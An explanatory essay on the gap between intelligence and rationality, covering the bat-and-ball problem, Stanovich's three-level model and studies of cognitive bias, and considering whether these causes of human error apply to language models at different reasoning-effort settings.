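# Why intelligent people reason badly, and which of the causes apply to AI

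## Intelligence, rationality and the gap between them

Intelligence is the general mental ability that intelligence tests measure. Rationality, as psychologists use the word, means holding beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals. The two only partly go together. People with high test scores still misjudge probabilities, argue badly for their own side and put money into hopeless schemes, and psychologists disagree about why. AI systems built on language models raise a similar question because they learn from a vast amount of human writing. Such a system might make a human error for the same reason people do, for a different reason, or only because the error appeared in the writing it learned from.

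### What the tests measure

*Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a statement signed by 52 researchers, calls intelligence "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. The case for a single general ability goes back to Charles Spearman, who reported in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call whatever the tests have in common *g*. Beneath *g*, they usually distinguish two narrower abilities. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems where stored knowledge doesn't help, and crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skills a person builds up through schooling and experience. Most intelligence tests include scores for both, according to *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*. Vocabulary questions are a common measure of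 crystallised intelligence, and non-verbal puzzles are a common measure of fluid intelligence, as *To What Extent Is General Intelligence Relevant to Causal Reasoning?* explains. Some of these puzzles use only shapes and require no knowledge beyond simple ideas like many and few, or up and down.

In *What intelligence tests miss*, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2014) distinguish two kinds of rationality. They call a person epistemically rational when their beliefs match the available evidence, and instrumentally rational when they take the appropriate action given their goals and beliefs.

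One of their test items for epistemic rationality concerns a virus that one person in 1,000 carries. A medical test always detects the virus, but also comes back positive for 5 per cent of people who do not have it. Someone picked at random tests positive, and the question is how likely they are to carry the virus. The most common answer is 95 per cent. But among 1,000 people, the test will flag the one carrier and about 50 of the other 999 (0.05 × 999), so the chance is about 1 in 51, or 2 per cent. People who answer 95 per cent have neglected the base rate, which is how common the virus is.

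Instrumental rationality is harder to assess because people have different goals, and an unusual preference is not necessarily a mistake. Researchers therefore look for choices that change when only the wording changes, or choices that hardly any goal would justify. In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) asked people whether they would rather have $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month. Anyone who takes the smaller sum turns down a return of almost 12 per cent in a month, which compounds to 280 per cent in a year. In Frederick's view, ordinary reasons for impatience, such as inflation or the risk that the payer defaults, do not justify turning down so high a return.

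Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later combined 20 subtests of rational thinking into the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking. In ORBITER's *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?*, Stanovich describes it as a research tool that still lacks norms and percentiles. Common intelligence tests contain no items of this kind, but that alone does not establish a gap, since the same people might do well on both kinds of test. The gap is the part of rational performance that intelligence does not predict, and its size is in dispute. Stanovich and West find modest correlations between intelligence and rational thinking, while some psychologists doubt that intelligence leaves much unexplained.

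Clever people who act foolishly surprise us partly because of how we define intelligence. Many definitions include good judgment, which makes an intelligent fool close to a contradiction. Critics of IQ tests such as Howard Gardner and Robert Sternberg broaden the word further, to cover practical or interpersonal intelligence. In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, Stanovich instead argues for keeping "intelligence" for what the tests measure, so that the abilities they leave out need their own names.

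In *Dysrationalia*, Stanovich (1993) coined a term for the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. He modelled it on the way educational psychologists diagnosed learning disabilities, which was to look for a discrepancy between a child's intelligence and some other ability. A child of adequate intelligence who has great trouble reading, for example, may have dyslexia. The article appeared in the *Journal of Learning Disabilities* and was partly a provocation. Stanovich argued that if new disabilities could be defined this easily, specialists ought to think harder about the part intelligence plays in the definition. The term has outlasted that argument, but it only labels a discrepancy and doesn't explain what causes it.

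### The bat-and-ball problem

In the best-known demonstration, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat is a dollar dearer than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The answer that springs to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05, or 5 cents.

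Frederick combined this problem with two others like it to make the Cognitive Reflection Test, which he gave to 3,428 people, most of them university students. A third of participants solved none of the problems and 17 per cent solved all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where scores were highest, just under half solved all three.

He had several reasons to think that the wrong answer comes first, even to people who end up right. In the margins of the answer sheets, people had often crossed out 10 cents and written 5, but never the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 per cent of others would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 per cent, presumably because they had been tempted by the wrong answer themselves. The strongest evidence is that people do much better on a similar problem, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents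 together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same and the numbers are less convenient (the bagel costs 12 cents), but no wrong answer comes to mind, so people have to calculate.

Psychologists commonly explain this with two types of processing. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) call a process Type 1 if it runs by itself once triggered, as face recognition does, and does not need working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. Type 2 processing does need working memory, and it allows hypothetical thinking. For example, a person can suppose that the ball costs 10 cents, without believing it, and see what follows. Type 1 processing is usually fast and often unconscious, but neither feature defines it. Many people call the two types System 1 and System 2, but Evans and Stanovich stopped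 using those names because they wrongly suggest that the brain contains exactly two systems.

In their theory, Type 1 processing supplies a default answer, and Type 2 processing may intervene. An override occurs when Type 2 processing stops the default and substitutes a reasoned answer. The default is usually right when the environment offers reliable cues and the person has had long practice with them. It goes wrong when such cues are missing, or when somebody else has arranged them for profit, as supermarkets do with their floor plans.

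The evidence for two types of thinking includes more than a handful of trick questions. Evans and colleagues gave people short arguments and asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises. People accepted 71 per cent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and 10 per cent of those with conclusions they did not find believable. Under time pressure, or with a second task occupying working memory, people rely more on belief and less on logic. If these conditions only made the task harder, we would expect people to guess more, which would weaken the influence of both belief and logic. Critics reply that a single process could follow both sorts of rules, and that the rules simply conflict. Evans and Stanovich agree that both types can be described as rules, but say this is irrelevant to whether one mechanism or two carry them out.

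The famous bat-and-ball problem is not a clear-cut example of override. In some experiments, people answer at once and then get a chance to rethink. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reports that most people who end with the correct answer gave it at the start, so they had nothing to override. Andrew Meyer, who published 59 new studies of the problem with Frederick in 2023, is sceptical of such findings for this problem because many of the quick solutions came from people who had already seen several versions of it.

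Meyer and Frederick's own results raise a different difficulty, which is that people can reflect and still not override their first answer, because they use the reflection to defend it. Nick Byrd, a cognitive scientist, recounts in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that nearly half of their online participants stuck to 10 cents after being told it was wrong. In another experiment, which Meyer describes in CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*, the researchers told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10. A second group worked out the prices for themselves, and most of them wrongly arrived at the same figures. When everyone was then asked whether the prices differed by $100, hardly anyone in the first group thought so, but three-quarters of the second group tried to argue that they did.

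### Proposed causes

Researchers have offered several explanations of the gap. One is that people are cognitive misers, who settle for the answer that takes the least mental effort even when they could do better. Another is problems with mindware, the cognitive scientist David Perkins's term for the learned rules, strategies and other knowledge that people use in reasoning. Mindware can be missing, as when nobody has taught a person about base rates, or contaminated, as with a belief in astrology. A third explanation is that minds use simple methods that suit some environments and limited computing power, and people make errors when they use those methods outside the conditions they fit. A fourth is that people are motivated to reason towards conclusions that suit them, and show myside bias by judging evidence in a way that favours what they already think. Other researchers doubt the gap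 and argue that intelligence, properly measured, already predicts most of rational performance.

Several of these causes could produce the same answer of "10 cents". One person may not bother to check, another may never have learned to set up an equation, and a third may subtract because that nearly always works with shop prices. Motive has little to do with the initial answer, though it may have something to do with defending it afterwards. We can't tell the cause from the error alone, and this matters even more when a machine makes the error.

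### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections whose strength can be adjusted. Nobody writes its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides its training into two main stages. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network. For text, the network predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. When a prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the connections to make similar predictions more accurate. The model learns grammar, facts and whatever else helps to predict what people write. That writing includes mistakes, so learning them can also improve the model's predictions.

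In post-training, developers shape how the model answers. They may train it on chosen examples, and they also use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. The reward can come from people's ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct. These two kinds of reward can conflict, because a person may give a high rating to a pleasing answer that is false.

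Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. The tokens in these steps are called reasoning tokens, and their number roughly measures the model's effort. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube", and explained away sugar's whiteness by saying that the cube is dropped into coffee. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, and chose the coffee bean. This looks a good deal like override, but the likeness is loose because Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 processing by its demands on human working memory, and because a model's written steps can also be repetitive or irrelevant.

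Developers and users partly decide how much a model reasons. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, lists five settings from low to max. Most of the models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium. OpenAI offers a similar control, which on some of its models goes down to no reasoning at all. People who use Claude through the chat interface can also choose a level, and Anthropic warns them that higher effort takes longer and uses up their allowance sooner. Users and providers therefore spend the time and money that extra reasoning requires.

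At any one setting, both companies' models reason longer about harder problems, and at low settings Claude can skip its reasoning entirely on simpler ones. This saves tokens, but it can cause errors when a problem looks simpler than it is, as the bat-and-ball problem did to the people who answered 10 cents.

### When a cause transfers

A cause of human error applies to an AI system if the condition behind the error in people also holds in the system, and changing that condition changes the error. The second requirement is harder to meet. A model set to low effort uses little computation on a problem, but if it gives the same wrong answer at high effort, the low effort did not cause the error.

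Suppose a model answers that the ball costs 10 cents. Its error has the same cause as a cognitive miser's if the model could have solved the problem, stopped early to save tokens, and gets it right when someone raises the effort setting. But extra tokens also help a model that cannot do the sum without writing it down, and that model's error would come from a limit on its ability. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to find out whether the model stops early when it has tokens left and the skill to use them.

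A different cause can produce a similar error. If the puzzle is changed to say that the bat costs $1.00, rather than $1.00 more than the ball, then the ball does cost 10 cents. But a model whose training data contained the original puzzle thousands of times might still answer 5 cents. This looks like human haste, where a person gives a ready answer without checking the wording. If the error comes from how often the original text appeared in training, then replacing the bat and ball with unfamiliar objects and prices should remove it, whatever the effort setting.

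The remaining possibility is that a model repeats "10 cents" only because people have written it many times. Saved effort would then explain the writers' error but not the model's. The direct test is to train a model on text without the error and see whether the model still makes it. An easier test is to look at mistakes that people make often but seldom write down, since a model that only copies should not make them.

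These results can occur together. A model may learn a wrong answer from its training text and then, at low effort, fail to override it. Cleaner text and more reasoning would then each reduce the error. But the two causes call for different remedies, and paying for more reasoning tokens is a waste if the problem lies only in the training data.

The bat-and-ball problem is a poor test for AI. By Byrd's count, the two papers that made it famous have each been cited more than 5,000 times, so the right answer has been in print for years and a model that says "5 cents" may only be repeating a memorized answer. A better test would use new objects and new prices but keep the round numbers that make the wrong subtraction tempting, which the banana-and-bagel version lacks.

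## The view that the gap is small

Tests of rational thinking and tests of fluid intelligence both consist mostly of unfamiliar reasoning problems, so we should expect many of the same people to do well on both. Some psychologists go further and think that rational thinking is the same thing as general intelligence. If they are right, there is little gap between intelligence and rationality for the other explanations to account for.

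### A twin study of cognitive reflection

Timothy Bates, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, makes the boldest case that the gap is small. Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, reports that Bates analysed data on 1,570 people from the Brisbane Adolescent Twin Study who had taken the Cognitive Reflection Test and tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning and patterns in letters and numbers. RiotIQ's *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability* describes the three statistical models he compared. One kept rationality separate from intelligence, and another let them overlap but left part of rationality independent. The third, which put rationality entirely under general ability, fitted the data best.

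Bates used twins to study where the overlap comes from. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if identical twins resemble each other more closely on a test, genes probably account for some of the differences in scores. Bates found that genes strongly influence both abilities and that much of this influence is shared. He concludes that irrationality is "one of the best IQ tests available". The genetic result adds less support than it seems to, since height and weight also share genetic influences but are different traits. The better fit of the single-ability model is stronger evidence that the two abilities are the same.

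In a forum discussion, *Study suggests that "rationality" can be used to measure one's cognitive ability*, readers of Bates's results put the correlation between the reflection test and general ability at .70, which means that general ability explains 49 per cent of the variance in test scores (.70 squared). Careless slips and lucky guesses also account for a good deal of the variance, because the test has so few questions. If slips and guesses made up 30 per cent, for example, only 21 per cent would remain for everything else, including any separate kind of rationality.

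A bigger problem is that Bates measured rationality with this one test, whose questions all involve arithmetic. Welsh, in *What is the CRT?*, describes a growing consensus that the test shares most of its variance with numerical and other cognitive abilities. Bates may therefore have only confirmed what few people doubted, that a test resembling a maths test measures intelligence.

Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, examined whether the test measures anything besides mathematical ability. Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel had earlier argued that it does not, and they designed the study with researchers who disagreed, including Frederick. The team gave 4,407 people eight reflection problems, which have a tempting wrong answer, and eight ordinary maths problems of similar difficulty, which do not. Scores on the two sets correlated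 at .75. Even so, reflection scores better predicted how people did on trick questions that needed no maths, what they chose when rewards were delayed or risky, and whether they rejected the paranormal. Maths scores were better only at predicting numeracy.

Meyer and his co-authors then told people which answers were wrong and let them try again. The average reflection score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight, and the revised scores behaved more like scores on a maths test. Some people could evidently do the sums but had not noticed that they needed to.

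This is good evidence against the claim that the test measures only mathematics, but weaker evidence against Bates, who also measured vocabulary and pattern-finding. A broader set of ability tests might explain some of what the maths problems did not.

### Broader measures

The evidence for a small gap comes from more than one short test. The Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, which Stanovich and his colleagues built to measure what intelligence tests leave out, still correlates at .695 with a brief ability test of antonyms, analogies and a word checklist. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) cites that figure and several earlier ones. Scores on an inventory of decision-making competence correlated at .61 with Raven's Matrices, a test of fluid intelligence that uses geometric patterns. In another study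 by Stanovich and West, a combined score for rational thinking correlated at .53 with scores on the SAT, the American college admission test.

A correlation of .695 means the two tests share about 48 per cent of their variance. That is a lot for a brief, mainly verbal test, and it counts against the view that intelligence tests miss most of rationality.

The same tendency appears with more specific skills. In the virus problem, people need to consider the false-positive rate, the chance that the test flags a healthy person. *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?* (Stanovich and West, 1998) found, in over 900 people, that those who saw that this rate mattered and used it properly scored higher on tests of cognitive ability. *Do Errors on Classic Decision Biases Happen Fast or Slow?* (Corser, Voss and Jasper, 2024) found that people who are better with numbers are less prone to several of the classic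 errors.

Researchers have also tested people outside the psychology laboratory. They asked a nationally representative sample of people over 50 in England how likely they were to live to certain ages, and compared the answers with official life tables. According to the University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions*, low scorers' forecasts were more than twice as inaccurate as those of people in the top 2.5 per cent for IQ. A modest correlation could produce a difference that large, because the comparison is between extremes. But the question matters to people planning a pension, and the sample was much broader than a class of psychology students.

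### Noise and narrow samples

Defenders of a small gap can also argue that most published correlations are too low. Two statistical problems push them down.

One is unreliable measurement. The reliability of a test is the share of the variance in its scores that is not random error, so a perfectly reliable test has a reliability of 1. Random error spreads people's scores out without adding anything to what two tests have in common, and this weakens, or attenuates, the correlation between them. The standard correction is:

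true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

In Burgoyne and colleagues' data, one test of base-rate neglect had a reliability of only .46, the version of Raven's Matrices had a reliability of .81, and the two correlated at .33. Correcting for unreliability means dividing .33 by √(.46 × .81), or about .61, which gives a correlation of .54 and raises the shared variance from 11 per cent to 29 per cent. The same correction raises the correlation between reflection and maths in Meyer's study from .75 to .88.

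The other problem is range restriction. Psychologists often study university students, whose test scores differ less than those of the whole population. If everyone in a sample has similar ability, then differences in ability can't account for much. Suppose IQ scores have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 15 in the population but only 10 in a sample of students, and that the sample shows a correlation of .30 with some test of rationality. If *r* is the correlation in the sample and *k* is the ratio of the two spreads, here 1.5, the estimate for the population is:

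*kr* ÷ √(1 + *r*²(*k*² − 1)) = .45 ÷ √1.1125 ≈ .43

This assumes that the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter at all levels of ability, which researchers cannot check with data from the students alone.

Stanovich and West are aware of both problems. They put the usual correlation between intelligence and individual tests of probabilistic or scientific reasoning at .20 to .35, and say that correcting it still leaves room for substantial discrepancies. Long tests such as the Comprehensive Assessment correlate better with intelligence than their separate parts do, because random errors on different parts tend to cancel out. But neither correction can turn a true correlation of zero into a positive one.

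### What a correlation of .54 means

Burgoyne and colleagues' study deals with much of the noise and some of the range restriction. They tested 331 people aged 18 to 35 from the Georgia Institute of Technology and elsewhere in Atlanta. About half had never been to college. Each person took ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality. The researchers estimated latent variables, which represent what several tests have in common. The random error in one test should be unrelated to the error in another, so a latent variable is in theory free of random error.

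The latent variables for intelligence and rationality correlated at .54, so they shared about 29 per cent of their variance (the square of .54). A model that treated them as the same thing, with a correlation of 1, fitted the data much worse. The .54 figure already allows for unreliable tests, so correcting it again would be a mistake.

If intelligence and rationality both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of .54, someone with an IQ of 115, higher than about 84 per cent of people, has roughly a one in four chance of being less rational than average. At an IQ of 130, the chance is still one in ten. So intelligence is a real advantage, but many bright people will reason worse than the average person.

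Only three of the four rationality tests went into this result. One asked people to judge whether a description fitted a member of a large group or a small one, such as 996 women and 4 men. Another used problems like the one about Linda, whom the researchers describe as a stereotypical feminist activist. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The third was the four-card task, in which people see cards showing A, D, 4 and 7 and choose the two that would test the rule that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. They should turn over the A and the 7, but many choose the 4, which cannot disprove the rule.

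These tests had something in common besides general ability. If general ability were all they shared, the correlation between the group-membership test and the Linda problems should have been about .14, based on the researchers' estimates of how strongly each depends on general ability (.31 × .45), but it was .49. The extra correlation could reflect a general tendency to think rationally, or something more ordinary, such as knowing the rules of probability or being used to that style of question. The four-card task, which has little to do with probability, was only weakly related to the other two. Burgoyne and colleagues acknowledge that their rationality factor mainly reflects probabilistic reasoning.

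They dropped the other test, a set of medical problems like the virus problem, because people who did better on Raven's Matrices gave answers further from the truth. In one of the problems the correct answer is 67 per cent. Someone who guesses 50 is 17 points off, while someone who reads the medical test's accuracy and answers 99.5 is more than 32 points off, so partly understanding the problem can produce a larger error than guessing. This may partly explain the result, although other ways of scoring gave the same pattern. Leaving the test out probably made rationality look more like a single ability than it is.

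Part of the overlap between rationality and intelligence seems to come from attention control, the ability to keep to a goal and suppress automatic responses. Burgoyne and colleagues measured it with tasks such as naming the colour a word is printed in when the word names a different colour. The correlation between fluid intelligence and rationality fell from .56 to .32 once they accounted for attention control.

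### Comparisons the subject cannot see

*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports the results that are hardest to reconcile with the small-gap view. Across seven studies, cognitive ability was uncorrelated with many of the best-known biases. These included base-rate neglect, the conjunction effect, framing (choosing differently when only the wording changes), anchoring (being drawn towards an irrelevant number), the sunk-cost effect (persisting with something because of what it has already cost) and myside bias.

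In a further experiment, however, more able students did better on the four-card task and were less prone to belief bias, the tendency to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. They were also less prone to denominator neglect, such as preferring 8 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 because 8 is the bigger number, and to probability matching. Suppose a light is red 70 per cent of the time and green the rest, in no particular order. Always guessing red is right 70 per cent of the time, but many people guess red on only 70 per cent of trials, which lowers their success rate to 58 per cent (.7 × .7 + .3 × .3).

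Much of the difference comes from how researchers set up the experiments. In a between-subjects design, each person sees only one version of a problem. One group estimates how likely it is that Linda is a bank teller, another estimates how likely it is that she is a feminist bank teller, and the bias shows up as a higher average in the second group. Nobody in either group has contradicted themselves, and even a clever person has no sign that the question tests for a bias. When both statements appear side by side, a person can see that one includes the other. Burgoyne and colleagues presented them this way, and scores on the Linda problems correlated at .39 with scores on Raven's Matrices.

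A between-subjects design also doesn't measure each person's bias. Researchers can only check whether the difference between the groups is smaller among more able people, which takes a large sample to detect. But sampling error is unlikely to explain why seven studies found results in the same direction. Marginal Revolution's *Keith Stanovich and what IQ is good for* (2009) concludes that people with higher IQs are more likely to behave rationally when told that rationality is at issue, and less so otherwise.

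Someone who thinks the gap is small could reply that these designs are unfair, because they count people as irrational for failing to make a comparison that nobody showed them. This is a reasonable objection to blaming people, but a less convincing defence of their rationality, because people usually see only one version of a choice in ordinary life. A patient may hear that an operation has a 90 per cent survival rate and never hear that 10 per cent of patients die. If the wording alone would change the patient's decision, being intelligent has not prevented the mistake.

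### Whether the biases go together

The discussion so far has treated rationality as one thing, but the evidence for this is mixed. Burgoyne and colleagues note that measures of rationality sometimes correlate only weakly with each other, and that analyses of several measures often find more than one underlying factor, citing a 2015 study by Predrag Teovanović and colleagues as an example. However, Grimm and Richter (2024) gave 299 people four tests, including cognitive reflection and belief bias, and found a general factor of rational thinking as well as factors specific to each test. The questions in all four tests contain a tempting answer or an easily missed possibility, so the tests may be more alike than tests sampled from all biases would be.

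Biases correlate only weakly with one another, which counts against both the view that general ability strongly drives all of them and the view that there is a single "rationality quotient" alongside IQ. Two biases that each correlate at .30 with general ability, and share nothing else, should correlate with each other at only .09. On the present evidence, general ability explains a substantial part of performance when the problem is easy to see, but little when the comparison is hidden. The rest looks more like a collection of separate weaknesses, possibly with different causes, than one missing ability.

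### What the view predicts for AI

If rationality is mostly general ability, more capable AI systems should be more rational, even if nobody trains them for it. A model that gets better at mathematics, science and programming should also neglect base rates and commit the conjunction fallacy less often. To test this, researchers would have to compare weak models with strong ones. Comparing only the best models would restrict the range of ability, and models of similar ability may still differ in how they reason.

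The prediction assumes that a model's abilities improve together, just as different abilities tend to be correlated in people. This is less certain for AI, because developers can choose what to train. For example, a model might improve faster at mathematics than at judging questions whose answers no program can check.

AI systems also permit an experiment that is nearly impossible with people. A person who has answered one version of the Linda problem will probably remember it when given the other. A researcher can give the same model both versions in separate conversations, with no memory carried over, and so measure that model's bias without revealing the comparison. If the small-gap view is right about AI, this bias should shrink as models become more capable. If AI systems resemble the people in Stanovich and West's studies, stronger models will do better when both versions appear together,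 but will be about as biased as weaker ones when the versions appear separately.

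## The view that people save mental effort

Stanovich explains much of the gap between intelligence and good reasoning by separating the ability to reason from the decision to use it. Intelligence tests measure the ability but mostly not the decision, so someone can score highly and still be a cognitive miser, a person who avoids mental effort. Stanovich and West call this a processing problem, and they call never having learned the right rule a content problem.

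### The three-level model

Two types of processing are not enough to explain why intelligent people make these errors. If Type 2 processing corrects wrong first answers and intelligent people are better at it, they should correct most of their errors. To solve this, Stanovich divided Type 2 processing in two, which gives the mind three levels.

The autonomous level contains the Type 1 processes, which include emotional reactions and rules that practice has made automatic. The model assumes that people differ little at this level.

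The algorithmic level is a person's reasoning capacity. Its central operation is cognitive decoupling, or keeping suppositions separate from beliefs, which makes hypothetical thinking possible. *A Taxonomy of Bias*, a summary of Stanovich's 2009 book, gives the example of someone who wants fruit from a tall tree and imagines ways to get it without confusing the imagined fruit with the real one. Decoupling takes a lot of effort, and Stanovich suspects that tests of fluid intelligence mainly measure how well people can do it.

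The reflective level consists of a person's goals and thinking dispositions, which are stable habits such as looking for evidence against one's own view. Evans and Stanovich say that the algorithmic level suppresses the automatic answer only when the reflective level triggers that process. They present the levels as a hierarchy of control, not three separate systems in the brain.

In the bat-and-ball problem, "10 cents" comes from the autonomous level. Whether the person checks it depends on the reflective level, and whether the check succeeds depends on the algorithmic level. Someone who is excellent at algebra but sees no reason to check will therefore give the same answer as someone who can't do algebra. According to *Intelligence and Rationality* (2019), a handbook chapter on the model, rational thinking and intelligence belong to different places in the model, so differences in rational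 thinking do not simply follow differences in intelligence.

In an interview, *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich suggests that evolution kept decoupling so tiring because an animal that spent too much time in imaginary situations would lose touch with the real one. This is hard to test, but the model only requires that thinking takes effort, whatever the reason.

A more serious worry is that the model could be true by definition. *Review of Rationality and the Reflective Mind* reads Stanovich as assigning every function that IQ tests measure to the algorithmic level alone. Under that rule, IQ tests could not measure the reflective level, whatever experiments showed. The model makes a claim about the world only if differences at the reflective level predict people's errors after we control for their ability.

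### Three miserly failures

People use the least mental effort when they don't engage Type 2 processing at all, which Stanovich calls defaulting to the autonomous mind. They do this when they evaluate something mostly by how it makes them feel, or when they answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem without checking.

In an override failure, Type 2 processing starts but does not prevail. Stanovich counts denominator neglect as an example. *A Taxonomy of Bias* describes an experiment in which people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean from either a can with 1 red bean in 10 or a bigger can with 8 in 100. Between 30 and 40 per cent of them chose the bigger can, and many knew it was a mistake. One said they chose it "because it looked like there were more ways to get a winner", although they knew the percentages were against them.

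Stanovich's examples of override failure also include poor self-control and, more controversially, some moral judgments. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a man in front of it to save the five. Those who would push him take longer to answer, and their brains show more activity in areas associated with overriding emotion. The delay is good evidence that they overrode something, but it doesn't show that they were right to. Someone who thinks pushing the man is wrong will not see refusing to push him as a failure.

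The remaining failure is called serial associative cognition with a focal bias. People do think the problem through, but they use only the model of the situation that comes to mind most easily. Stanovich illustrates it with a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Fewer than 20 per cent of people get this right. The tempting answer is that we can't tell, because we don't know whether Anne is married.

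The puzzle needs no specialist knowledge. People only have to consider both the case where Anne is married and the case where she isn't, but answering "we can't tell" seems to make that unnecessary. Similarly, people asked to estimate the number of murders in Detroit give higher numbers than other people asked about all of Michigan, which includes Detroit. They reason from what the name brings to mind, which is violence for Detroit but not for Michigan.

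In principle, each failure should look different. Someone who never engaged Type 2 processing should answer quickly and notice nothing wrong. Someone whose override failed should feel torn, and someone who reasoned from a single model may take a long time and still get it wrong. Evans and Stanovich report that people who commit the conjunction fallacy on the Linda problem answer faster than those who avoid it, which fits a failure to engage Type 2 processing. They know of no case of someone attributing a wrong answer to belief bias. On the four-card task, people tend to pick the cards that the rule mentions and then justify their choice by appealing to logic. The people who chose the bigger can of jelly beans were more self-aware by comparison.

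Stanovich warns against assuming that every error is fast and every correct answer slow. A person who has practised the correct rule for long enough can apply it instantly. He also does not expect people to save mental effort equally on every task, because different tasks lead to different failures. This is one reason he doubts that there is a single general factor of rationality.

### Why intelligence tests miss the habit

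Psychologists distinguish what people can do at their best from what they typically do. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli found in 1988 that supermarket cashiers' top speed at processing items correlated very little with their usual speed. An intelligence test measures people at their best, because the examiner tells them to try hard, makes the task clear and gives them problems that obviously require thought. Someone who reasons well under these conditions may seldom make the effort in ordinary life, where nobody tells them that a decision needs careful thought.

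The content of the tests also matters. Stanovich points out in the interview that their questions often have no tempting wrong answer, and that the instructions remove most of the ambiguity. The Linda problem has a tempting wrong answer and leaves people to work out what the question means.

*A Taxonomy of Bias* reports a correlation of .3 to .4 between intelligence and rational thinking when researchers tell people to be detached and objective, and a correlation of nearly zero otherwise. Evans and Stanovich write that when judging arguments, more able people suppress the influence of their beliefs only if researchers explicitly ask them to reason logically, so they evidently have this ability but don't use it unprompted.

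The model also implies that ability should matter less when a problem has an easy route to the right answer. This seems to be true of the four-card task. More able people largely lose their advantage in some realistic versions, where everyday knowledge points to the correct cards.

However, instructions cannot be the whole explanation. The students who took Frederick's reflection test also knew they were taking a test, and presumably wanted to get the answers right, but they had no sign that their first answer was wrong. Evans and Stanovich cite experiments showing that the more confident people are in an initial answer, the less time they spend reconsidering it, even on tasks where confidence has no relation to accuracy. The word "miser" is therefore slightly misleading, because although some people do decide that a problem isn't worth the effort, many never notice that it needs more effort.

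### Thinking dispositions

If the reflective level is real, people should differ in their thinking habits as well as their ability. Psychologists usually measure these habits with questionnaires. To measure actively open-minded thinking, they have people rate how far they agree with statements such as that one should always consider evidence against one's beliefs. Another scale measures need for cognition, which is how much people enjoy and seek out effortful thinking. Evans and Stanovich treat both as measures of how people use Type 2 processing. Two people may both reason explicitly about a problem, one slowly and carefully and the other quickly and casually.

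In a 2008 study of 793 students, West, Toplak and Stanovich found that the questionnaires predict some differences in reasoning that cognitive ability does not. After the researchers controlled for ability, actively open-minded thinking and need for cognition still predicted how well students avoided biases and how well they judged arguments with unbelievable or misleadingly believable conclusions.

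The effect is small. In 2011 the same researchers gave 346 students 15 problems on classic biases and five arguments in which belief could interfere with logic, and combined them into a single score for rational thinking. Tests of vocabulary and pattern-finding accounted for 17.3 per cent of the variance in this score, and tests of attention and working memory for another 5.6 per cent. Three questionnaires, on open-mindedness, superstition and concern for future consequences, then added only 2.1 per cent.

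This result may understate how much thinking habits matter. The questionnaires ask people to describe themselves, and a closed-minded person may believe they are open-minded. The bias problems were also a noisy measure, with a reliability of only about .48. Even so, 2.1 per cent is weak support for the idea that thinking habits belong to a distinct level of the mind.

### The Cognitive Reflection Test as a measure

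The Cognitive Reflection Test presents people with a tempting wrong answer and records whether they take it, so it doesn't rely on how they describe themselves. In the 2011 study, it correlated with rational thinking at .49, more strongly than any other measure. The researchers added it to their analysis last, after the ability tests, the attention and memory tests and the questionnaires, and it still accounted for a further 11.2 per cent of the variance in rational thinking. They took this as evidence that the test measures miserliness directly, whereas intelligence tests measure only the computing power available.

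This result is much stronger than the one for the questionnaires, but many of the problems on which the test predicted performance also had tempting wrong answers. To some extent the researchers used one set of trick questions to predict another, and they acknowledged that the test partly measures rational thought as well as predicting it. Its success is therefore unsurprising, and doesn't show whether people fell for the tricks because they were saving effort or for some other reason.

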